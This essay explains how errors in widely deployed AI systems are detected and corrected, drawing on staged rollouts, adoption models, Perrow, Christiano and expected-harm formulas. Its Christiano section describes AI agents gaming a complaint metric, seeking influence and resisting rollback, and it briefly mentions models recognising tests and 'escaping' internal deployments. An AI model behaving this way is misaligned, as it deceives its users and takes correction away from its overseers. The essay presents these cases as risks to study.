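# Detecting and correcting errors across many deployed AI systems

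## How errors in many AI systems are found and corrected

Correcting errors in deployed AI means finding faults in systems that people already use, working out the cause, and removing the fault everywhere the systems run. Older industries have the same problem, which carmakers handle by recalling vehicles and software firms by sending out patches. It is more serious in AI because thousands of organisations build their products on models trained by a few companies, so one fault can appear in all those products on the same day.

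A developer is the company that builds a model, and a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own language model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When the developer and deployer are different organisations, users suffer the harm, the deployer hears about it, and often only the developer can repair the model.

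### One error from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a developer maintains a customer-service model that 4,000 online shops use to handle refunds. The model works as an AI agent, which carries out tasks through tools and software with little step-by-step instruction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes agents from chatbots by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. This agent reads the customer's request, looks up the order, and either issues the refund or emails a refusal.

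The shops accept returns within 30 days of delivery. One Monday the developer releases an update, and the model starts counting the 30 days from the order date. It now politely refuses refunds that the shops owe to customers whose parcels came late. Each shop handles 50 refund requests a day, and the model wrongly refuses one on average, which adds up to 4,000 wrong refusals a day across all the shops.

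The error occurs on day 0 without causing a crash. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers often cannot anticipate specific failures like this. The report lists a similar documented failure, in which a system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers.

On day 9, a support supervisor at one shop reads a complaint, checks the order and sees that the refusal was wrong. The supervisor can pay that customer but cannot change the model or see what is happening at the other 3,999 shops. A message to the developer stays with its support desk for a week, reaching an engineer who can act on it on day 16.

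The engineer then has to trace the error to its cause, which could be in the shop's settings, the model, or the software between them. No single party can see all three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that, in products that let businesses build their own agents, the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. Developers also see only part of the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably join separate requests from a customer's software into one session. The engineer therefore needs the shop's own records, and finds the faulty update on day 21.

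A manager takes two days to decide whether to withdraw the update, because doing so would also remove its improvements. Meanwhile, the shops must decide whether to stop their agents. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, four that ran autonomously had none, and some business platforms offered only the option of stopping every agent at once. A shop on such a platform must choose between wrong refusals and no service. Even precise controls have limits. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button does not help users who cannot tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

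On day 23 the developer restores the earlier version, a step engineers call a rollback. Shops that reach the model over the internet get the fix that evening. Shops that run their own copy must install it themselves, and the last one does so on day 31.

Two measures describe how well this went. Detection delay is the time between an error first occurring and someone with the power to act learning of it. Here it is 16 days, because the supervisor who noticed the error after nine days could not repair it. Correction delay is the time between detection and the end of the harm. New refusals stop on day 31, but the customers whom the shops turned away have still lost money. If the shops need until day 61 to find and repay them, the correction delay is 45 days.

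By the time the engineer hears of the error, the model has wrongly refused 64,000 refunds. The message sat in the support desk's inbox for a week, and passing it on at once would have prevented 28,000 of those refusals, more than occurred during the whole search for the cause. Cutting the search from five days to one would have prevented 16,000.

### The four feedback channels

A feedback channel is a way for news of an error to reach someone who can correct it. There are four: incident reports, audits, public scrutiny and elections. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. The supervisor's message was the simplest form of incident report. An audit is a planned examination of a system or its records by someone other than its operators.

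| Channel | Who operates it | What it can see | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside examiner whom a company hires or a regulator appoints | Records, test results, a sample of decisions | On a schedule, typically once a year |
| Incident report | A developer, deployer or injured person, writing to a company, a regulator or a public database | Events that somebody has recognised as harmful | Within days of that recognition, if anyone files |
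| Public scrutiny | Journalists, researchers, campaigners | What victims tell them, what outsiders can test, what companies publish | At any time, on no schedule |
| Election | Voters | The general record of the people who make and enforce the rules | Every few years |

The political science paper *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies, and the distinction helps to sort the ways of finding errors in AI systems. Notes on the paper from MIT OpenCourseWare describe "police patrols" as centralised, active and costly, with officials reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", Congress instead enables citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies, for example by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. Audits of AI systems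 are a form of police patrol, while incident reports and public scrutiny act as fire alarms. Elections determine who will be in office to respond to the problems that either one finds.

Audits find errors slowly unless somebody pays for frequent ones. If the refund error began at a random point between two yearly audits, it would run for six months on average before the next audit. At 4,000 wrong refusals a day, that comes to about 730,000. The auditor would still have to sample the right records to find the error.

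Alarms are faster, but they work only if someone raises them. A customer who loses $40 over a late parcel probably blames the shop, and no newspaper will cover the story. Public incident registers do not close this gap. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), depends on journalists' reports, and Hoffmann expects it to over-represent incidents that grab attention. Outsiders who investigate for themselves find little public information. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. Voters can remove a minister who ignored a scandal, but they depend on the other channels to learn about it.

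### What sets many copies apart from one machine

When a boiler fails, one building goes cold and the caretaker can switch the boiler off. The refund model's errors are harder to correct because its copies share the same faults, they work faster than anyone can check, and some of their actions cannot be undone.

Shared faults produce shared-cause failures, in which many systems fail at once from one source, such as a common model or update. The idea comes from reactor safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records a common-cause failure when two or more components fail or degrade within a chosen period because of a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them. In the refund case, the update is the cause and its delivery to every shop is the coupling mechanism. Many AI agents could also be coupled through their models, since nearly all 30 agents in the index relied on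 three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Staufer and colleagues warn that this makes each family a possible single point of failure, though they add that it also leaves evaluators with only a handful of models to study.

A shared model also weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another, as a shop might do by setting a second agent to check the refusals of the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents with the same base model can fail on the same inputs, so their agreement can look like confirmation even when they are wrong. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence from deployed systems limited. Critics also fear that algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone in a field decides with the same algorithm, will shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden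 and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises that risk.

Even a single agent can generate intermediate steps faster than its users can meaningfully review them, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. After enough requests for permission, people stop reading what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, partly fit this account. New users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40% of sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible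 for programmers, who are watching their own work, but nobody is watching the refund agent overnight.

Some actions by AI agents cannot be undone. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made these judgements. The sample covered one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half the calls were in software engineering, so the share could be quite different in banking or medicine.

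*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats reversibility as the chance of detecting a harm multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If the shops identify six in ten of the customers they wrongly refused and repay half of those, three in ten get their money. Rolling back the model does not help the other seven, because it leaves past decisions unchanged. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly cautions that emergency off-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

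### One decision and a whole population

A reviewer who checks a single refusal wants to know whether that customer got the right answer, while someone who oversees all the copies wants to know how often the answers are wrong, for whom, and since when.

Lawyers and engineers classify human oversight by where the person stands. In the loop, a person approves each decision. On the loop, a person watches and can step in. Over the loop, people set the rules and study results in bulk, which scales to any number of decisions but "sees individual harm late", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The book recommends layering these arrangements by stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or those affecting vulnerable people. That is sensible, but it would have missed the refund error, since $40 falls below any threshold a shop would set.

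The choice of unit also changes how large a risk appears. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability depends on which event is being considered. A given interaction is usually unlikely to cause harm, but the chance that at least one does so during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and over time. For *n* independent interactions that each go wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the refund case, *p* is 2%, so the chance of at least one error in a day is 64% for one shop with 50 requests, and an error is practically certain across 4,000 shops. Gasiola and colleagues add that a company which assigns zero probability to any harm it has not observed has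 a reason to collect less data.

Suppose each shop does collect data and has an employee read one refund conversation a day. After a month, a given shop has a 45% chance of having seen at least one wrong refusal, which it would probably attribute to bad luck. Together the shops read 4,000 conversations a day, and the first day's conversations include about 80 wrong refusals, all about late parcels. Anyone with all the records could spot the fault within a day, but nobody has them all because the shops are competitors and the records belong to their customers.

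*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the population-scale monitoring gap, meaning that some patterns are not observable from any single participant's position. Its examples are contagion and collusion, in which agents influence one another, but the gap also exists for the refund copies, which never interact. Existing checks do little to close it. Fairness audits and safety training each deal with one model at a time, and according to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), none of these methods shows how a population of interacting agents behaves together.

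### Three positions and what divides them

Some people would release AI systems gradually, monitor them in use and correct errors as they appear. Others would limit how many people a system can reach, and what it may do, until tests show that its likely errors are tolerable. A third group would accept wide deployment but rebuild oversight so that reports of errors spread faster and pass through people who are independent of the company at fault.

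*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the main text in favor of gradual correction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI abilities leap ahead suddenly, and expect people to prepare better for each stage once they have reached the one before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends different methods for different kinds of harm. It relies on quality management, human review and user feedback in some situations, and on rapid containment where harm repeats quickly but stays local. Where harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for risk assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards. Passi and Singh are closest to the rebuilders, since they call for audit rights, access to incident records and independent review.

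The refund error suits gradual correction fairly well, since the money can be returned. If the error had cancelled a prescription instead, the 16 days would have been much more serious. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Do failures spread faster than people notice them? Would a shop using a rival model have avoided the error, or do different systems fail in the same cases? Can auditors find a fault that is visible only across many deployers, and do incident reports reach someone who can act on them? Will bad publicity or a lost election get a company to act when it would rather wait? How much of the harm can still be undone once someone finds the error?

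## The case for deploying gradually and correcting errors as they appear

Supporters of gradual correction believe that nobody can find all of an AI system's faults before people use it. OpenAI calls the approach iterative deployment and has practised versions of it since 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages to see whether people would misuse it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) says it saw no significant misuse and then published the whole model. It sold access to the stronger GPT-3 over the internet because it could change that access later if harmful uses appeared. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot change access in this way.

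OpenAI defends gradual deployment most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It writes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

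Narayanan and Kapoor favour a similar policy for a different reason. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, while OpenAI expects them to begin within a few years. Both rely on learning from use, but only Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline leaves plenty of time for it.

### What testing misses

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so during testing its predictions partly relied on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. More tests on the same records would have repeated the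 mistake.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that works alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group of employees used the model and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is OpenAI's account of its own decisions, but it describes gradual deployment working as its supporters say it should, on a small group and before any public release.

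Models have also become harder to test because they can often tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. OpenAI therefore replays conversations that users had with an older model, removing that model's reply and having the new model write one instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that most existing tests give little evidence of how often a fault will occur in use. Replay gives better evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations, in which the typical forecast of a fault's frequency was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst were off by a factor of about 10. GPT-5.2 took 5.1% of replayed conversations for tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones, whereas it recognised conventional tests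 nearly every time.

Replay weakens the claim that developers can learn only by releasing, since it tests a new model without exposing anyone to it. But it needs records from earlier releases, and those may be a poor guide to what people will do with a more capable system. It also cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

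### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, a developer first releases a system to a small share of users, then widens the release if no fault appears. For example, if a system handles 10 million sessions a day, the developer might give the new version 1% of them, or 100,000 a day.

| How often the fault occurs | At the 1% stage | After full release | Time at the 1% stage for a 95% chance of at least one case |
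|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 10 a day | 1,000 a day | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 10 days | 10 a day | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | One every 100 days | 1 a day | 300 days |

The method works very well for the most common fault in the table. If the developer needs three days to notice the fault and withdraw the version, about 30 sessions go wrong instead of 3,000. The rarest fault almost always gets through, because a week at the 1% stage has a 7% chance of producing even one case. After full release, it occurs every day. That hardly matters if each case costs a customer $40, but if each case empties a company's bank account, the first stage has given its users very little protection.

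The table shows how many errors occur, but someone still has to notice them. Had the developer of the refund model sent its update to 40 shops instead of 4,000, the model would have made 40 wrong refusals a day, but there would also have been a hundredth as many supervisors who might spot one. Without deliberate checking, the first complaint would probably have taken longer to arrive. A small stage makes close checking affordable. The 40 shops handle 2,000 refund requests a day, and a reviewer who reads 150 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal on the first day. A developer that releases in stages without paying for that reviewer benefits much less.

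### Gans's model of learning by adopting

Joshua Gans (2024) models this argument over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In each period, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. If AI turns out to be harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew AI was harmful would choose not to adopt it. At the start, the planner puts the chance of harm at µ.

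Gans assumes that evidence of harm comes only from use. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner learns this during the first period equals first-period adoption, *x*₁, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If no such evidence appears in that period, the planner's estimate of the probability that AI is harmful falls from µ to µ(1 − *x*₁) / [µ(1 − *x*₁) + 1 − µ]. For example, a planner who starts at 40% and adopts at half scale would lower the estimate to 25%.

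If the planner can withdraw AI after bad news, full adoption yields *b* − µ*d* in the first period and δ(1 − µ)*b* in the second, where δ is the weight the planner gives to the future. The sum is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but adding the two payoffs gives a plus sign.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and δ of 0.9, a planner who can learn adopts when the chance of harm is below 49%, compared with 33% for one who cannot. At 40%, the first period loses 0.2 on average and the second gains 0.54, because the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless.

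If adoption is irreversible, bad news comes too late for whatever society has already adopted. The same numbers then give these levels of first-period adoption:

| Starting estimate of harm | No way to learn | Learning, reversible adoption | Learning, irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about a technology's risks only by using it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) instead assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they find that adoption should be gradual. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" and accepts that it favours delay when adoption is hard to reverse. Replaying old conversations falls somewhere between lab learning and learning from use, because it happens in a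 lab but uses records of past adoption.

Gans's model is a weaker argument for *gradual* release than it first appears. When adoption is reversible, the model implies that the planner should adopt fully or not at all, because it assumes that the chance of discovering a harm grows in proportion to use, so a 1% release would reveal a harm only 1% of the time. This assumption underestimates small releases, since a 1% release finds a one-in-10,000 fault within hours. For such faults, a small release reveals almost as much as a full one and does a hundredth of the harm. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. The proportional assumption fits better where harm emerges only from wide use. One of Gans's examples is schooling, where AI makes assessment harder and students might lose motivation.

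The planner in the model also stops all use as soon as the news arrives, so the correction delay is zero, whereas it was 45 days for the refund error. A long delay makes reversible adoption more like irreversible adoption and moves the best choice towards the cautious column of the table.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used it but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in areas where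 mistakes are dangerous. They had catalogued about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Recent figures support this for businesses. Citing Census Bureau surveys, Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Consumers have adopted AI much faster. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in early 2026, and in September OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion. If OpenAI first released a new version to 1% of those users, it would reach 12 million people.

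The business figures suggest that there is time to learn about new uses of AI, since three quarters of firms have yet to start using it. They are little help in judging new versions of a system that people already use. The refund shops may have taken years to hand their refunds to an AI agent, but the faulty update reached all 4,000 of them on one Monday. People were also already using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the update it withdrew in 2025, so slow adoption did not protect them. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption means use, and that a product's release does not change anyone's habits overnight, but this applies only to people who have not yet formed the habit, and their number falls every month.

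### Defences that improve through contact

Gradual deployment also lets society learn. "Society must have time to update and adjust" to more capable AI, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, and people adjust more readily to something they have used. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

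In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor develop the idea under the name of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples come from computer security. When the internet allowed malicious software to spread by itself, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report weaknesses, built safer browsers and distributed fixes faster. Automated tools that find software flaws faster than any person could are free to download, and defenders have gained from them because they can run the tools on their own systems from the inside. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the upper hand for a time and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore doesn't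 protect against misuse, and their case on misuse depends entirely on how quickly defenders improve.

In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms. They want policymakers to react quickly to unforeseeable effects rather than rely on preventing every harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, would apply the same approach to safety rules. He compares AI companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries, finds inadequate and revises. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments.

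### Errors that nobody can afford to make once

The main objection is that people can only learn from mistakes they survive. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that if there is a decent chance that AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objects to where the company places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks OpenAI's post subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

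OpenAI responds by making an exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for abilities whose dangers are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The list includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company has since become more cautious. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model gets a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra under these rules and accepts that they slow its releases. Twelve days later it went further and proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

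This compromise is sensible, but it is in tension with the reason for iterative deployment. To apply the exception, a developer has to recognise an error too serious to risk before it happens, yet the case for learning from use rests on the claim that developers often cannot foresee their systems' failures. A danger that nobody has thought of will not be judged plausible and measurable, so it will go through the ordinary stages. The early stages can also cause harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes models that caused trouble outside OpenAI before the public had access to them.

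Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection differently. They accept that AI poses serious risks of misuse but doubt that holding models back would reduce them for long. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. They would rather put effort into defences that work against any attacker, such as checking orders for synthetic biological material. This is a strong argument about misuse, because if one company withholds a dangerous ability, another will soon supply it. It is much weaker for accidents, because a developer that fixes a faulty agent before releasing it prevents the harm the fault would have caused, whatever its rivals release.

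## The case for limiting exposure before errors appear

People who favour limits also accept that tests miss faults, but they would restrict a system first and relax the restrictions later. They argue that developers who cannot foresee how a system will fail cannot promise that the worst failure will be slow enough to notice or mild enough to repair.

Limiting exposure reduces the harm from an error even if nobody hears of it any sooner. If the refund error had affected 40 shops instead of 4,000, the same slow reporting would have allowed 640 wrong refusals instead of 64,000. A staged rollout also starts with few users, but the developer widens it unless a fault appears, whereas a limit stays in place until the developer can justify a wider release.

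### Accidents built into the system

The argument is older than AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow made it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow thought it was a mistake to blame them, because nobody in the control room could have seen what was happening inside the plant.

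Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. He argued that when a system has both properties, some accidents are "normal", because they follow from the design however rarely they happen. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

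Perrow's advice depended on how much damage a technology could do and how easily society could replace it. He wanted to abandon nuclear power, restrict shipping and gene-splicing research, and tolerate chemical plants and air travel while improving them. He would probably have tolerated the refund agent too. One update reached all 4,000 shops at once, which is tight coupling, but the shops do not affect one another and a late refund does little damage. Agents that trade with each other, or settle payments in seconds, fit his description much better. Perrow placed industries on his scale by judgement, not measurement, so his scheme helps a regulator decide which systems to worry about but not how strict to be.

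### Depending on systems that nobody can switch off

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, applied a similar worry to AI. He expected a more gradual failure, in two parts, than the usual picture of catastrophe, in which one malicious system takes its creators by surprise. He thought that picture was probably wrong.

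People may hand more and more work to AI systems that are very good at improving whatever people can measure. The measurements could then keep improving while the things they stand for get worse. For example, if a shop rewards its refund agent for reducing complaints, the agent could learn to word its refusals so that customers give up. The supervisor would see fewer complaints as the problem grew. Incident reports depend on someone noticing harm, so this kind of error disables the fastest feedback channel.

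In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that serves them. Society eventually reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In such a failure, many systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time, and people depend on them too heavily to turn them off. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained that a rollback would no longer work once people have delegated most of the world's work to AI, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI system that does not want the change reversed. He also points out, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that people who deploy a system today often have to understand it quite well, and that AI may take over this job too.

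Christiano does not treat this forecast as the most likely outcome. He wrote under the post that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. One reader objected that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a collapse. Another replied that in China's warlord era many military commanders broke away at around the same time without a firm agreement. Carl Shulman thought the halfway stage would not last, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo the earlier damage. Shulman's objection is the strongest of these, but it depends on people being able to tell which systems are well behaved, and the first part of the story puts that in doubt.

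Christiano's argument also implies that a limit would have to preserve people's ability to function without the system. A cap on the number of users does little if those few users include the firms that run the power grid.

### Expected harm as a product

Perrow and Christiano describe a danger without calculating it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, attempt the calculation. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though they write in their own names, and they begin with a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability that a borrower defaults, times the share of the money it would then lose, times the amount it has lent. The version for an AI agent is

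expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

The probability of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance that any one step is harmful and *T* is the number of steps the agent takes before a person checks. The severity is the size of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is reversibility, the chance that someone detects and remedies the harm in time. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is the money, records or systems the agent can access.

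Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. Each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful and the agent takes 20 steps between checks, so the probability is 2.0%. The agent can reach $50,000. A harmful payment typically takes 40% of that, and the company recovers the money three times in ten, which makes the severity 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The expected harm is about $277 per session. If the agent runs for 40 steps, the probability rises to 3.9%. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

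Audits and incident reports can affect a session's harm only through ψ. A company that caps payments at $5,000 cuts expected harm by 90%, even if it never detects a bad payment.

Multiplying averages in this way is accurate only when the three factors vary independently, but an attacker raises all three at once. Someone who tricks the agent into a harmful action will also hide the logs and try to gain wider access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

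### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared fault

Insurers can cover many houses because the houses usually don't all burn down at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet of agents running on one model lacks this protection. They split each agent's harm into a part specific to that agent and a part that affects every agent at once, such as harm from a bad update. They then measure the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent, which is its mean over the worst outcomes (here, the worst 1% of days). As the fleet grows, the agent-specific parts average out, but the common part remains. If a common fault occurs with probability *p* and causes harm *M* to each agent, the expected shortfall approaches *Mp*/(1 − τ) plus the ordinary average harm, where 1 − τ is the share of outcomes that count as worst.

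Suppose ordinary errors cost each shop $10 a day, and on any day there is a 0.5% chance of a bad update that costs a shop $1,000. Each shop loses an average of $15 a day whether or not the shops share a model, but if they do, a bad update hits all of them on the same day.

| Number of shops | Daily loss per shop on the worst 1% of days, separate models | The same, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
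| 1 | $510 | $510 |
| 40 | $63 | $510 |
| 400 | $26 | $510 |
| 4,000 | $18 | $510 |

With separate models, about 20 of the 4,000 shops have a bad update on a typical day, and the total barely changes from day to day. With a shared model, no shop has a bad update for months, and then every shop loses $1,000 at once.

The left-hand figures assume that the separate models fail independently. If models from rival developers make the same errors, a shop gains less by switching, and how similar those errors are has to be measured. Dung and Mai (2025) likewise argue that several layers of safeguards are worth much less if one weakness defeats them all. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents that copy one another more under stress can fail together even when each runs a different model with its own independent faults.

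Nagaraj and Lee's formula for irreversible harm comes close to a direct argument for limiting exposure. The part of the floor that comes from the common fault is proportional to *g*(1 − *c*), where *g* is the share of the fleet exposed to that fault and *c* is the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Neither fleet size nor detection affects this part of the floor. Cutting the exposed share from all agents to a tenth of them therefore gives the same reduction as leaving every agent exposed and blocking nine tenths of the extra risk.

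### Acts that monitoring cannot stop

If irreversible acts occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period *T* is 1 − e^(−Λ*T*). Suppose agents with access to a company's main database destroy it beyond recovery once in 20 years on average. The chance of losing it in a given year is then 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this chance stays the same no matter how many monitors the company adds, how often they check, or what they are allowed to interrupt. The company can lower it only by changing what the agents can do, for instance by giving them read-only access.

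The proof depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. In the model, the act takes no time, and its rate depends only on the actions available to the agent. A monitor can therefore detect the deletion only as it happens, which is too late for even an instant response.

The assumption fails in two common situations. First, a reviewer may see the request before the agent carries it out. If the reviewer stops nine deletions in ten, the yearly chance falls from 4.9% to 0.5%, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that prevention then becomes partly replaceable. Second, some acts take time to become final. A bank transfer that settles the next morning can be cancelled overnight, so monitoring works if it is faster than settlement. Nagaraj and Lee count a deliberate delay of this kind as prevention because somebody has to build it in beforehand. That is reasonable, but it makes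 the theorem seem a stronger case against monitoring than it is. Much of the practical advice is to create a delay and monitor during it.

The result follows almost directly from its assumption. It is useful because it leads designers to ask, for each dangerous action, how long a person has to intervene between the agent's first move and the point of no return. Trading firms already act on the answer by setting limits in their order systems that stop an agent from sending an oversized order, rather than relying on review after the exchange has filled it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls looked irreversible, which suggests that these actions are rare enough for designers to handle one by one.

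Monitoring does much better against harm that builds up. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a faulty trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would breach it after 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 checks to detect the fault with confidence. If it checks ten times a second, it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, in time to slow the agent down. If it checks every 30 seconds, it takes more than 17 minutes.

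All of these figures, including those in the examples here, are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say they chose plausible parameters to show the structure of the problem and did not calibrate any of them to a real deployment. They call estimating real rates the main unsolved problem. The theorems can therefore show which measures affect which part of the risk, but not whether the irreversible part is large enough to justify a limit.

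### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

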